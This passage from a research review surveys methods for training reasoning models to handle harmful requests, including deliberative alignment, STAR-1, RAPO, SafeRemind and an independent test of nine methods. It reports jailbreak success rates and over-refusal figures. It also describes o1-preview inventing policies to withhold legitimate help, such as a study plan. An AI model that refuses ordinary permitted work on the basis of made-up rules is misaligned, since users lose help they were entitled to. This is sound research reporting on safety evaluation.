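3. It deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same traces and answers without them. The traces refer to the rules, so the model has to learn what the rules say.
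4. It applies reinforcement learning. The model responds to more requests, and the judge, which still sees the rules, supplies the reward.

People write the rules but don't write or label any of the traces or answers. The Astral Codex Ten post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes the method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought".

In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded request for a way to take payments that the police can't trace. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, identifies it as an attempt to trick the model, cites the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. The prompt doesn't contain that policy, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

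A model that recalls rules from memory can also invent them. In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) reports using an automatic monitor to search about 100,000 responses by o1-preview, an early version, for deception. The monitor flagged 91 responses in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one, a user wanted a study plan for a university application, and the model decided that writing it would be cheating. Because the monitor was used to detect deception, it could have missed other refusals based on invented rules.

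### Did it make o1 safer?

The system card compares o1 with GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. The table converts its scores into error rates.

| Test | Error | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | Unsafe answer | 1% | 0% |
| Harder harmful requests | Unsafe answer | 28.7% | 8% |
| Toxic conversations from real users | Unsafe answer | 5.5% | 2% |
| Standard harmless requests | Refusal | 9% | 7% |
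| XSTest (harmless lookalikes) | Refusal | 7.6% | 6% |
| Harmful requests with images | Unsafe answer | 1% | 4% |
| Harmless requests with images | Refusal | 52% | 4% |

On text, o1 gave fewer unsafe answers and fewer wrong refusals. On images, it gave slightly more unsafe answers but far fewer wrong refusals, which raised its Cal from 0.47 to 0.92. OpenAI also reports that o1 beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a combination of resisting jailbreaks and answering the harmless questions in XSTest, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

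These comparisons can't isolate the effect of learning the rules, because o1 also differs from GPT-4o in its general training and in thinking before it answers. The low over-refusal rate may not extend to harder lookalikes either. o4-mini, a later model in the same series, wrongly refused 49% of the harmless prompts in *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*

OpenAI also tested o1 with more computation at answer time. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Deliberative Alignment* that this made o1 "somewhat better", but that computation was measured on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the amount of thinking. Zaremba and colleagues followed this up with experiments on effort and attacks.

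Thezvi considers the method good at stopping jailbreaks, but points out that the test attacks were designed for models without it. He mainly objects that deliberation helps a model apply rules without making the rules right. If the rules are wrong, or the model has already learned aims that conflict with them, more careful reasoning could make its behaviour worse. A reader comments that a rule against causing something doesn't specify what to do when an action has only a small chance of causing it. Many safety decisions involve this kind of uncertainty. For example, any answer about painkiller doses has some chance of reaching a person who intends harm, and a rule that only prohibits helping such people doesn't define how much risk is acceptable.

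### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI has since used deliberative alignment for its open GPT-OSS models. It has also changed what it asks its models to do, for example by introducing safe-completions in GPT-5.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the company's public guidance on model behaviour around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI kept firm boundaries but retired much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. A model can apply a specific rule by recalling it and checking whether it fits, but it has to deliberate more when two values conflict, because it must weigh them. However, o1 learned from OpenAI's internal policies, so the new public guidance doesn't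 by itself show how the company trains its current models.

### Copying the method by imitation

Because OpenAI's training data is private and reinforcement learning is expensive, academic researchers have built open versions that rely on imitation alone. One of the earliest was SafeChain, a set of 40,000 examples that Jiang and colleagues released in 2025. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 generated the examples' reasoning, which addresses safety but doesn't cite written rules.

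In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) followed OpenAI's approach more closely and used only 1,000 examples. They began with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 collections and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o assigned each request to one or more of eight categories, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers wrote a policy for each category. Given each request and the relevant policy, R1 produced a reasoning trace and an answer. GPT-4o then scored the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 received full marks on all three, and the researchers selected 1,000 of these, balancing topics and sources.

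They trained five small copies of R1 on the result. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors. The table shows average scores on four safety tests and five reasoning tests.

| Model size | Safe responses, before → after | Reasoning score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8% → 90.3% | 44.2 → 43.0 |
| 7 billion | 45.4% → 93.3% | 60.4 → 57.4 |
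| 8 billion | 55.7% → 94.6% | 56.3 → 55.2 |
| 14 billion | 64.5% → 95.6% | 70.2 → 68.8 |
| 32 billion | 68.4% → 96.1% | 74.8 → 76.1 |

Training the 7-billion-parameter model on all 40,000 SafeChain examples raised its share of safe responses to only 70.6%. Training it on 1,000 other examples made by the STAR-1 method, which GPT-4o had scored lower than those selected for STAR-1, raised the share to 83.9%. Careful selection therefore accounts for part of STAR-1's advantage, and the use of written rules may account for some of the rest.

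When the researchers trained the models on the answers alone, without the reasoning traces, the share of safe responses fell from 93.3% to 79.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 90.3% to 54.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Ordinary chat models, however, did slightly better when trained on answers alone. Safety examples may work best when they match the way a model already responds. Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *More Thinking, Less Talking*, ask whether a model could benefit from deliberating without writing out its reasoning, since a visible trace can show attackers how the model judges requests.

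STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, and two of the models trained on it wrongly refused an average of 31.1% of the harmless questions in XSTest. Adding up to 915 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data lowered this to 21.9%, but unsafe responses on the safety tests rose from 6.0% to 9.7%. If real requests produced the same changes and 5% of them were harmful, adding these examples would be worthwhile unless helping with a harmful request was more than about 47 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

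### The safety tax

Safety training can also weaken the reasoning ability that earlier training produced. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in s1.1-32B, an Alibaba chat model with added training on reasoning examples. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses, using either data from SafeChain, which had long reasoning traces, or DirectRefusal, which had the same short reasoning trace before every refusal.

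| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. Training on the same short reasoning trace may have taught it to reason less about everything. SafeChain reduced reasoning ability less, but it also prevented fewer harmful answers. Huang and colleagues call the lost ability a "safety tax" and argue that it seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

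The size of the tax varies widely, however. On a graduate-level science test, training on SafeChain lowered s1.1's score by about 7 percentage points and that of LIMO, another reasoning model, by about 8, but it lowered the score of the 32-billion-parameter copy of R1 by only 1. Huang and colleagues suggest that training does less damage when the examples resemble the model's own output, and SafeChain's traces came from a version of R1. This could also explain why training on STAR-1 did so little damage, since R1 wrote its traces and all five test models were copies of R1. Huang and colleagues also set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, five times as high as it was for STAR-1.

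The tax doesn't always come with better safety, either. After training on SafeChain, LIMO gave harmful answers to 30.5% of the test questions, compared with 29.5% before. Yong and Bach remedied self-jailbreaking by mixing safety examples into the reasoning data instead of adding them afterwards, and found no measurable tax.

### Is imitation enough?

DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning, while R1's copies learned only to imitate its output, so comparing these models is a way to compare the two kinds of training. In one run of *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, R1 and its 32-billion-parameter copy both refused 8% of the harmless prompts, but R1 refused 85% of the harmful ones and the copy only 65%. This gave R1 a Cal of 0.77 and the copy 0.57. The copy had learned to write traces about a third longer than R1's, averaging 4,729 characters against 3,533, but it had not learned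 to judge requests as well.

The difference of 0.20 is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, but it may overstate the usual gap. R1 averaged 0.71 over three runs, so if the copy's 0.57 was typical, the gap would be 0.14, about the smallest that one run can reliably detect.

R1 is also about 20 times larger than the copy, which DeepSeek built on a different base model, one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The paper argues that size alone doesn't produce good decisions, because DeepSeek's V3, a chat model as large as R1, scored only 0.55. This evidence is indirect, since V3 doesn't write a trace. QwQ, a reasoning model the same size as the copy, is a closer comparison. It averaged 0.74, which shows that a model of that size can match R1 but doesn't show which part of QwQ's training was responsible.

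Reinforcement learning alone isn't enough. The paper notes that o4-mini and the thinking version of Qwen3 235B were probably trained with it too, yet they had the lowest Cal scores. It suggests that R1 benefited from a reward that scored the harmlessness of the whole response, including the reasoning trace.

Imitation can still improve safety, despite the copy's result. DeepSeek trained the copy on R1's general output, whereas STAR-1 uses traces selected for good reasoning about safety. Training the same 32-billion-parameter copy on 1,000 of these traces raised its safe responses from 68.4% to 96.1%.

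### Unsafe behaviour from the original model

Some of a model's earlier behaviour can survive even good training. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small chat models on reasoning traces from seven "teacher" models, using the roughly 41,000 requests from which Wang and colleagues selected STAR-1. Larger teachers gave safer responses but didn't reliably produce safer students. Small teachers did more damage to their students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on tests of mathematics and general knowledge after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

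The researchers then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many of the requests that a student had initially failed, more than half of the eight responses were safe. The students could therefore respond safely to these requests, but not consistently.

Unsafe responses also looked more like the work of the student's original model. To measure this, the researchers ran each response through the model before and after training and compared the internal activations at the last token:

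similarity = (*h*<sub>after</sub> · *h*<sub>before</sub>) / (‖*h*<sub>after</sub>‖ ‖*h*<sub>before</sub>‖)

Here each *h* is a list of activations from the same layer, and a similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Unsafe responses tended to have higher similarity. Choosing the response with the lowest similarity out of eight cut the attack success rate by 28% to 35% of its original value on three tests. After the students had gone through reinforcement learning, the same method still cut the rate by 22% to 48%. Choosing the response in which the model was most confident raised the rate by 46% to 87%.

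The method requires eight responses instead of one, and it lowered scores on the mathematics and general-knowledge tests by 8% and 11%. The reason it works is also less certain than its effect. Original chat models refuse most openly harmful requests. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the students, responded safely to 95.5% of the requests in StrongREJECT when Wang and colleagues tested it without added training. If an unsafe response is very similar to what the old model would write, the old model's tendencies may have caused it, or ordinary helpful text may just resemble the old model's writing. In the second case, the method may only favour refusals, and the researchers' measures of usefulness don't include harmless requests that look dangerous.

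### Learning to check answers

In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that imitation teaches a model to produce safe answers without teaching it to recognise them. They gave copies of R1 a set of safety rules, a request and an answer, and asked whether the answer was safe. The 7-billion-parameter copy had an F1 score of 48.4% before safety training and 32.2% after training on STAR-1, both below the 62.4% expected from random guessing. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter copies also became worse at this task after training on STAR-1, although their answers to harmful requests became much safer.

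The researchers' method, SInternal, trains the model only to check answers. The model writes eight responses to each request, and Claude Sonnet 4 reviews them against written rules, explaining any violations before it gives a verdict. The researchers then train the model to write the same reviews, using about 6,000 examples and no ideal answers for it to copy. The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter model, including versions trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers to harmful requests and safe, helpful answers to harmless ones.

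| Training | ASR, StrongREJECT (open requests) | ASR, Fortress (disguised) | ASR, WildJailbreak (disguised) | Harmless requests not fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.2% | 52.6% | 44.4% | 4.4% |
| SafeChain | 24.9% | 48.2% | 45.2% | 0.4% |
| STAR-1 | 0.6% | 28.2% | 18.4% | 6.0% |
| SInternal | 0.6% | 19.2% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.0% | 12.2% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
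| STAR-1, then reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 7.8% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| SInternal, then reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

This is a better test of imitation than comparing R1 with its copy, because every row starts from the same model. STAR-1 works as well as SInternal on open requests but less well on disguised ones, and reinforcement learning alone does better than either. Using STAR-1 before reinforcement learning further improves resistance to disguised requests but also increases wrong refusals. These results support OpenAI's decision to use both stages.

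The WildJailbreak figures probably overstate SInternal's lead over STAR-1. SInternal's training included 2,000 requests from that collection, as did the reinforcement learning, but STAR-1's training did not. Fortress wasn't part of the training, so it gives a fairer comparison, though SInternal still had about six times as many training examples as STAR-1.

Learning to check answers for safety seems to change what models write in their traces. On WildJailbreak attacks, models trained with SInternal considered the safety of their possible answer in 50.4% of traces, compared with 28.4% after STAR-1 and 16.0% without added training. When they did so, the answer was nearly always safe. But the models remained vulnerable to attacks that target their reasoning. One set of these attacks succeeded 62% of the time even after SInternal and reinforcement learning, compared with 92% to 98% after the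 other methods.

### Rules supplied at answer time

A model that learns its rules in training needs more training whenever they change. A children's story service and a travel planner may also need the same model to follow different rules. Developers can instead put the rules in the prompt, but this makes every request longer and requires the model to find the rules that apply.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, built a benchmark called SpecBench to test this. It covers five uses, including children's stories, health education and computer code, with 103 rules and 1,500 requests. Some rules set limits on safety, and others describe what a helpful answer should contain. A response that breaks any safety rule scores zero. Any other response scores:

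0.3 + 0.7 × (share of the helpfulness rules it follows)

The researchers also proposed Align3, which requires no training and guides the model's thinking in three steps. The model first reasons about how to satisfy the helpfulness rules. When the model is about to stop thinking, the software inserts the safety rules and has the model revise its plan. The model then checks the plan against all the rules before it answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, which had all the rules in its prompt in every case.

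| Method | Responses that broke no safety rule | Helpfulness rules followed | Overall score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 64.3% | 70.6% | 51.0 | 946 |
| Thinking on | 70.0% | 73.8% | 57.3 | 1,550 |
| Thinking on, made to continue | 70.1% | 73.5% | 57.3 | 1,837 |
| Align3 | 76.4% | 74.8% | 62.9 | 1,832 |
| Thinking off, repeated rewriting | 67.2% | 77.6% | 58.0 | 37,626 |

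Making the model think for longer had no benefit, but Align3 raised the overall score by more than 5 points using the same number of tokens. The content of the extra thinking therefore mattered more than its length. For the 8-billion-parameter copy of R1, ordinary thinking lowered the score from 36.0 to 35.0, while Align3 raised it to 42.8.

SpecBench also shows that training a model mainly to refuse can make it less helpful. RealSafe-R1, a version of the same copy with extra safety training, broke no safety rule in 83.6% of its responses but followed only 37% of the helpfulness rules. The chat version of GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 82.1, and the researchers attribute much of that score to safe-completions. They used GPT-4.1 to help write the benchmark and to grade all the responses, which could favour some models, though they also checked its grades against human judgements.

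### Teaching the reasons

Explanations may help a model handle cases that its training didn't cover. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model on their reviews' verdicts without the explanations. Its attack success rate on Fortress, where the disguises were new to it, rose from 19.2% to 46.8%, close to the 52.6% it had before any safety training. On open requests, which were of a familiar kind, the rate rose only from 0.6% to 2.9%.

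Anthropic has tested a broader version of this idea. Its constitution for Claude sets out how the model should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model to advise people about their own dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on this test almost to zero, even though giving advice is a different task. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

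These experiments test what a model does when it faces a dilemma itself, so they are only indirect evidence about how it handles requests from users. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Direct practice on test cases failed in this way in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach its models why the principles in its Model Spec matter.

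## Can the amount of safety reasoning be matched to the risk?

Researchers have trained small models to reason longer about safety when a prompt is more complicated, and those models give far fewer harmful answers. It isn't clear that matching the length to the prompt caused the improvement, and an independent test found many more wrong refusals after the same training. Inserting safety reminders into a model's reasoning trace mostly makes the model stricter. OpenAI tried sending sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a reasoning model, but about a month after announcing the plan, it chose a faster model instead.

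### Rewarding safety reasoning that fits the prompt

Wei and colleagues argue that safety reasoning must grow in proportion to a prompt's complexity. In the model they measured, before it was trained with their method, safety reasoning took up a smaller share of the reasoning trace as prompts became more complex. They developed RAPO (Risk-Aware Preference Optimization, February 2026) to correct this. It sorts prompts into levels of complexity and sets a target length for the safety reasoning at each level.

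| Level | Type of prompt | Length in the warm-up | Length that earns the full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct request, harmful or harmless | 2–3 sentences | 2–4 sentences |
| 2 | Indirect request, such as role-play or a hypothetical scenario | 4–6 sentences | 5–8 sentences |
| 3 or higher | Complex task, such as code or a request in several steps | At least 8 sentences | More than 8 sentences |

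Training starts with a warm-up on 400 harmful prompts from StrataSword, which are already labelled by level, and 400 harmless ones. For each prompt, the model follows instructions to write a paragraph of safety reasoning of the right length, then continues with the rest of the trace and the answer. The researchers train it on the result. The safety paragraph always comes first, which makes it easy to extract and means the model considers the risk before it can write anything dangerous. Harmless prompts get a safety paragraph too, because otherwise the model might learn to reason about safety only after noticing a danger.

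The second stage is reinforcement learning, with 300 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, 100 plain ones from STAR-1 and a set of harmless prompts. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a copy of the original model acts as judge and scores them:

total reward = reward for the safety paragraph + reward for the answer

The safety paragraph scores 1 if it is adequate for the prompt's level, 0 if it is superficial or excessive, and −1 if it is invalid, for instance because it starts solving the task. The answer scores 1 for refusing a harmful prompt or properly answering a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. Training then makes responses that scored above the average for their prompt more likely.

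A model that refuses a harmful prompt after a superficial safety paragraph scores 0 + 1 = 1, while one that complies after an adequate paragraph scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the decision usually counts for more than the reasoning. But when the model makes the same decision in every response to a prompt, only the safety paragraph can make their scores differ, and training can still push its length towards the target.

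### Complexity is a stand-in for risk

RAPO's judge is instructed to assign each prompt a level based on how complicated or indirect it is, and partly on how long it is. Despite the method's name, the levels don't depend on how much damage the request could do. A one-sentence question belongs to level 1, a prompt of two or three sentences to level 2, and a longer one to level 3 or above. The judge then decides whether the safety paragraph is adequate mainly by counting its sentences, so the reward largely depends on whether the length of the safety reasoning matches the length of the prompt.

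A one-line question about a dangerous pathogen would therefore get two to four sentences of safety reasoning, while a long, harmless request to repair a spreadsheet would get more than eight. Judged by expected loss, the pathogen question deserves more thought. Complexity is still a reasonable guide to whether a request is disguised, since disguising one usually takes extra words. A judge could also consider severity and uncertainty, but Wei and colleagues didn't test one that did.

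### How well RAPO works

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. STAR-1 is the set of 1,000 examples of reasoning over rules, and "answer reward only" means reinforcement learning without the warm-up or any reward for the safety paragraph.

| Training | ASR, HarmBench (plain) | ASR, SORRY-Bench (disguised) | ASR, WildJailbreak (disguised) | Refused harmless XSTest prompts | General reasoning score |
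|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 14.5% | 16.6% | 62.3% | 0.8% | 63.0 |
| STAR-1 | 1.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 10.0% | 60.1 |
| Answer reward only | 9.5% | 11.6% | 38.5% | 4.8% | 61.6 |
| RAPO | 0.0% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 60.3 |

RAPO cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 62.3% to 7.4%, while the best of five other methods left it at 16.9%. Compliance with the harmless prompts in XSTest fell from 99.2% to 90.4%. Across the two tests, Cal rose from 0.37 to 0.83. If wrongly helping is 20 times as bad as wrongly refusing, and a company saw the same error rates on its users' requests, RAPO would reduce the company's expected loss only if more than about 0.8% of those requests were harmful.

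The researchers also tested parts of the method separately on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Version | ASR, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70.9% |
| Warm-up only | 36.1% |
| Warm-up, then reward for the safety paragraph only | 34.4% |
| Warm-up, then reward for the answer only | 22.3% |
| Warm-up, then both rewards | 15.8% |

The warm-up alone halved the ASR. Adding a reward for only the safety paragraph lowered it very little further, whereas adding a reward for only the answer lowered it by another 14 points. Rewarding both lowered it by 6.5 points more than rewarding the answer alone. The paper doesn't report over-refusal rates for these tests, so some of the 6.5 points could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. Training on harmful prompts alone gave an ASR of 14.7%, slightly lower than the full method's, but the paper doesn't report whether removing the harmless prompts,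 which are meant to prevent wrong refusals, led to more of them.

None of the versions rewards the same amount of safety reasoning for every prompt. Testing one that does would show whether matching the amount to the risk matters. If a model that always wrote eight sentences about safety did as well as RAPO, the benefit would come from more safety reasoning at the start of the trace, and the levels would only save tokens on simple prompts.

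The judge's scores are another reason for doubt. In the last round of training, it rated only 39% of Qwen3-8B's safety paragraphs as adequate and 54% as superficial. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 22% and 76%. Both models had become much safer even though most of their safety reasoning still fell short of the target. A different judge rated 78% of the safety paragraphs from a small copy of R1 as adequate, but Wei and colleagues suggest that the Qwen judges were stricter.

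### Rewarding only the answer, or rewarding exploration

TARS, the method in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trains a model on both harmful and harmless prompts, rewarding safe responses to the harmful ones and helpful responses to the harmless ones. It sets no target for the length of reasoning, so the model learns from these rewards how much to think. The trained model reasoned longer about less clear-cut requests, so a model may not need an explicit length target to adjust how much it thinks.

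In the TARS paper's own tests, the method balanced safety and wrong refusals better than imitation or reinforcement learning without a reasoning trace. When Wei and colleagues used TARS to train Qwen3-8B on their own data, the model complied with 35.3% of the WildJailbreak prompts and refused 8.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts. RAPO was much better than TARS at resisting disguised requests, but slightly more likely to refuse harmless ones.

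Kim and Kumar argue that rewarding only the outcome can leave reasoning as a formality. Their method, called SEAR (June 2026), gives opposite rewards to the two parts of a response to a harmful prompt. An automatic moderation tool scores each part for harmfulness from 0 to 1:

reward for the trace = the trace's harmfulness score, up to 0.3

reward for the answer = 1 − the answer's harmfulness score

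The idea is that a model that explores the harmful reading of a request will be better at recognising when a request has no such reading. The cap of 0.3 removes any reward for making the trace more harmful than that.

At first, the researchers added the two rewards together and applied the sum to the whole response. The traces became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. The researchers then stopped training on responses whose answers were already fully safe, which made the traces less harmful because safe answers usually follow safe reasoning. Training worked when they applied each reward only to its own part of the response.

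On a combined score for resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts, the 1.5-billion-parameter SEAR model reached 0.930, compared with 0.909 for a TARS model with 7 billion parameters and 0.892 for a model that Kim and Kumar trained with an answer reward alone. The score is a quadratic mean:

score = √((safety² + compliance²) / 2)

This formula favours uneven results. A model with 100% safety and 80% compliance scores 0.906, slightly more than one with 90% on both. A model that refuses everything still scores 0.707, although its Cal would be 0. A lead of 0.02 could therefore come from less balanced results rather than better judgement.

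SEAR was able to recover from harmful reasoning. When the researchers replaced the start of its trace with harmful reasoning from another model, its answers had an average safety score of 0.90 on one set of harmful requests, compared with 0.61 for Qwen3-1.7B. But a model trained with the sum of the two rewards scored 0.89, so separating the rewards contributed little to this result. SEAR's training rewards exploration only on prompts that the researchers labelled harmful. On harmless prompts, the reward depends only on whether the answer is helpful, which doesn't directly encourage the model to weigh two readings of an ambiguous request.

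### Inserting reminders while the model thinks

A developer can also change a model's reasoning without retraining it by adding text to the reasoning trace as the model writes. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that traces leading to safe answers often included a question such as whether the request broke a safety policy, while traces leading to unsafe answers almost never did. The researchers treat these questions as a way to make the model reconsider, and their method, SafeRemind, adds one when the trace lacks it.

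SafeRemind uses the model's confidence to choose the moment. At the end of each line of the trace, the software calculates the entropy of the next token:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible token, and the sum covers all of them. Entropy is low when one token is much more likely than the rest. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the entropy is about 0.5 using natural logarithms. If *H* falls below 0.5, the software inserts a one-sentence instruction to reconsider whether the request is harmful. By default it does this at most once.

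The researchers interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has settled on a course. In their data, entropy was lower on average just before the model wrote a safety question to itself (1.30) than before other text (1.47). This is evidence about when such questions appear, but it doesn't connect low entropy with danger. Entropy also falls whenever the next word is obvious, whether the text is a recipe or a plan for a robbery. SafeRemind therefore times its reminder by the model's confidence, without estimating the risk.

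The researchers compared this timing with reminders in fixed positions, using the 7-billion-parameter copy of R1.

| Position of the reminder | Safe responses to harmful requests | Refused harmless XSTest prompts | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| In the prompt | 86.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Always in the trace | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| In the answer | 99.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
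| In the trace when entropy is low (SafeRemind) | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

SafeRemind preserved mathematical ability better than any fixed reminder, but it was only slightly better than a reminder that is always in the trace at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts minus the share of harmless prompts refused was about 0.71 for SafeRemind and 0.68 for the constant reminder. SafeRemind's timed reminder led to fewer wrong refusals but more unsafe answers, as a weaker reminder would. Allowing up to four reminders instead of one raised the share of safe responses to 97.0% and the share of wrong refusals to 24.4%. Kim and colleagues describe the method as a control that a company can set according to how much protection it needs.

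They also had the model write its own reminder so that the wording would match the request. The model then responded safely to only 68% of the harmful requests, compared with 90% with the fixed sentences. Its reminders tended to be ambiguous, apparently because the harmful request influenced them too.

### An independent test of nine methods

The Princeton study *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026) tested nine safety methods on four open models. Three of the methods, SafePath, PSR and SafeRemind, add text to the reasoning trace. SafePath starts every trace with a five-word phrase about safety. PSR has the model check every 32 tokens whether its text is harmful and, if so, rewrite the most recent part.

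The other six, which include STAR-1 and RAPO, involve training. R1-ACT trains models on traces that begin with an assessment of harmfulness, while SafeKey gives extra training on the sentence where a trace turns towards safety. ThinkSafe trains a model on its own safe responses, and STAIR searches for safer lines of reasoning and trains the model to prefer them. The table shows the results for two of the four models.

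| Method | Qwen3-8B: ASR | Qwen3-8B: ORR | Qwen3-8B: Cal | GPT-OSS-20B: ASR | GPT-OSS-20B: ORR | GPT-OSS-20B: Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.07 | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.29 |
| PSR | 86.9% | 6.1% | 0.07 | 29.8% | 42.7% | 0.28 |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% | 11.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 49.2% | 0.30 |
| SafePath | 68.2% | 13.5% | 0.18 | 22.5% | 48.8% | 0.29 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 0.14 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 0.14 |
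| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 0.16 | 71.0% | 19.4% | 0.10 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 0.05 | 54.6% | 46.7% | −0.01 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 0.25 | 18.8% | 52.3% | 0.29 |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 0.30 | 44.0% | 67.5% | −0.12 |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 0.01 | 26.4% | 68.6% | 0.05 |

None of the 36 combinations of method and model lowered both error rates. The Princeton researchers conclude that the methods mostly trade one error for the other. The three methods that add text raised Phi-4-Reasoning's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 38.5% to more than 70%.

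That conclusion is too strong for RAPO on Qwen3-8B. The ASR fell by 52 points while the ORR rose by 29, and Cal rose from 0.07 to 0.30. Making a very lenient model stricter would be expected to raise Cal somewhat. One way to estimate the effect of strictness alone is to assume that the model refuses any request whose suspicion score exceeds a threshold, and that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width. Under these assumptions, lowering the threshold until Qwen3-8B refused 35% of harmless prompts would make it refuse about 52% of harmful ones. With RAPO, it refused 65%. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO raised Cal from 0.08 to 0.32, which is also more than strictness alone would explain.

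On the other two models, RAPO raised both error rates. GPT-OSS-20B ended with a negative Cal, which means it refused a larger share of harmless prompts than of harmful ones. Retraining seems especially risky for this model, which OpenAI had already trained with deliberative alignment. STAR-1 nearly tripled the model's ASR. The new examples may have taught it worse reasoning habits than the ones they replaced.

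The researchers also repeated their count of switches in stance to check whether the methods made the traces more deliberative. In almost every case, the methods that add text reduced both the total number of switches and the number that affected the answer, by as much as 95% in Phi-4-Reasoning. Training on a model's own traces, as ThinkSafe and STAIR do, also reduced both. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use traces from other sources, made the final decision harder to predict at the first token of the trace. They largely preserved the switches that affected the answer but didn't reliably add more.

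### Why the two RAPO results differ

Wei and colleagues measured an ASR of 7.4% and an ORR of 9.6% for Qwen3-8B with RAPO. In the Princeton test, the rates were 34.7% and 35.0%. Several differences could contribute to the gap.

Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a classifier found harmful content in the trace or the answer. The Princeton researchers counted any answer that their four moderation tools didn't treat as a refusal, so an evasive but harmless reply could count as a success. Their attack success rate for Qwen3-8B on WildJailbreak was 85.7% even before training, compared with 62.3% in the RAPO paper. They also added 500 expert-written prompts about threats to national security and public safety, and the model complied with these 91.2% of the time before training.

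The choice of harmless prompts matters at least as much. XSTest is fairly easy. In the Princeton team's tests, the untrained Qwen3-8B refused only 1.1% of it, close to the 0.8% in the RAPO paper. But the main Princeton test used three other collections, two of them full of harmless prompts that look dangerous. GPT-OSS-20B refused 7.9% of XSTest and 58.1% of one of these collections, so a model can look well balanced on one set of harmless prompts and very strict on another.

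The Princeton researchers also ran three rounds of reinforcement learning instead of ten. They had to adapt RAPO to the way Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B mark their traces, which may partly explain why it failed on those models. Their version of SafeRemind checked entropy at every token, compared it with the recent average instead of a fixed threshold, and could add up to three reminders.

The RAPO paper is good evidence that the method makes small Qwen and R1 models resist disguised requests, while handling easy harmless prompts only modestly worse. The Princeton test is good evidence that the models do much worse on difficult harmless prompts, and that developers can't assume the method will work on a different family of models. Neither result shows that the models became better at judging intent in general. RAPO takes its harmful training prompts from WildJailbreak and its harmless ones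 from elsewhere, so a model could learn to refuse anything written in WildJailbreak's style. WildJailbreak also supplied four-fifths of the Princeton test's harmful prompts. It contains harmless prompts in a similar style too, and testing RAPO on those would show whether the models learned to refuse based on style.

### Routing sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

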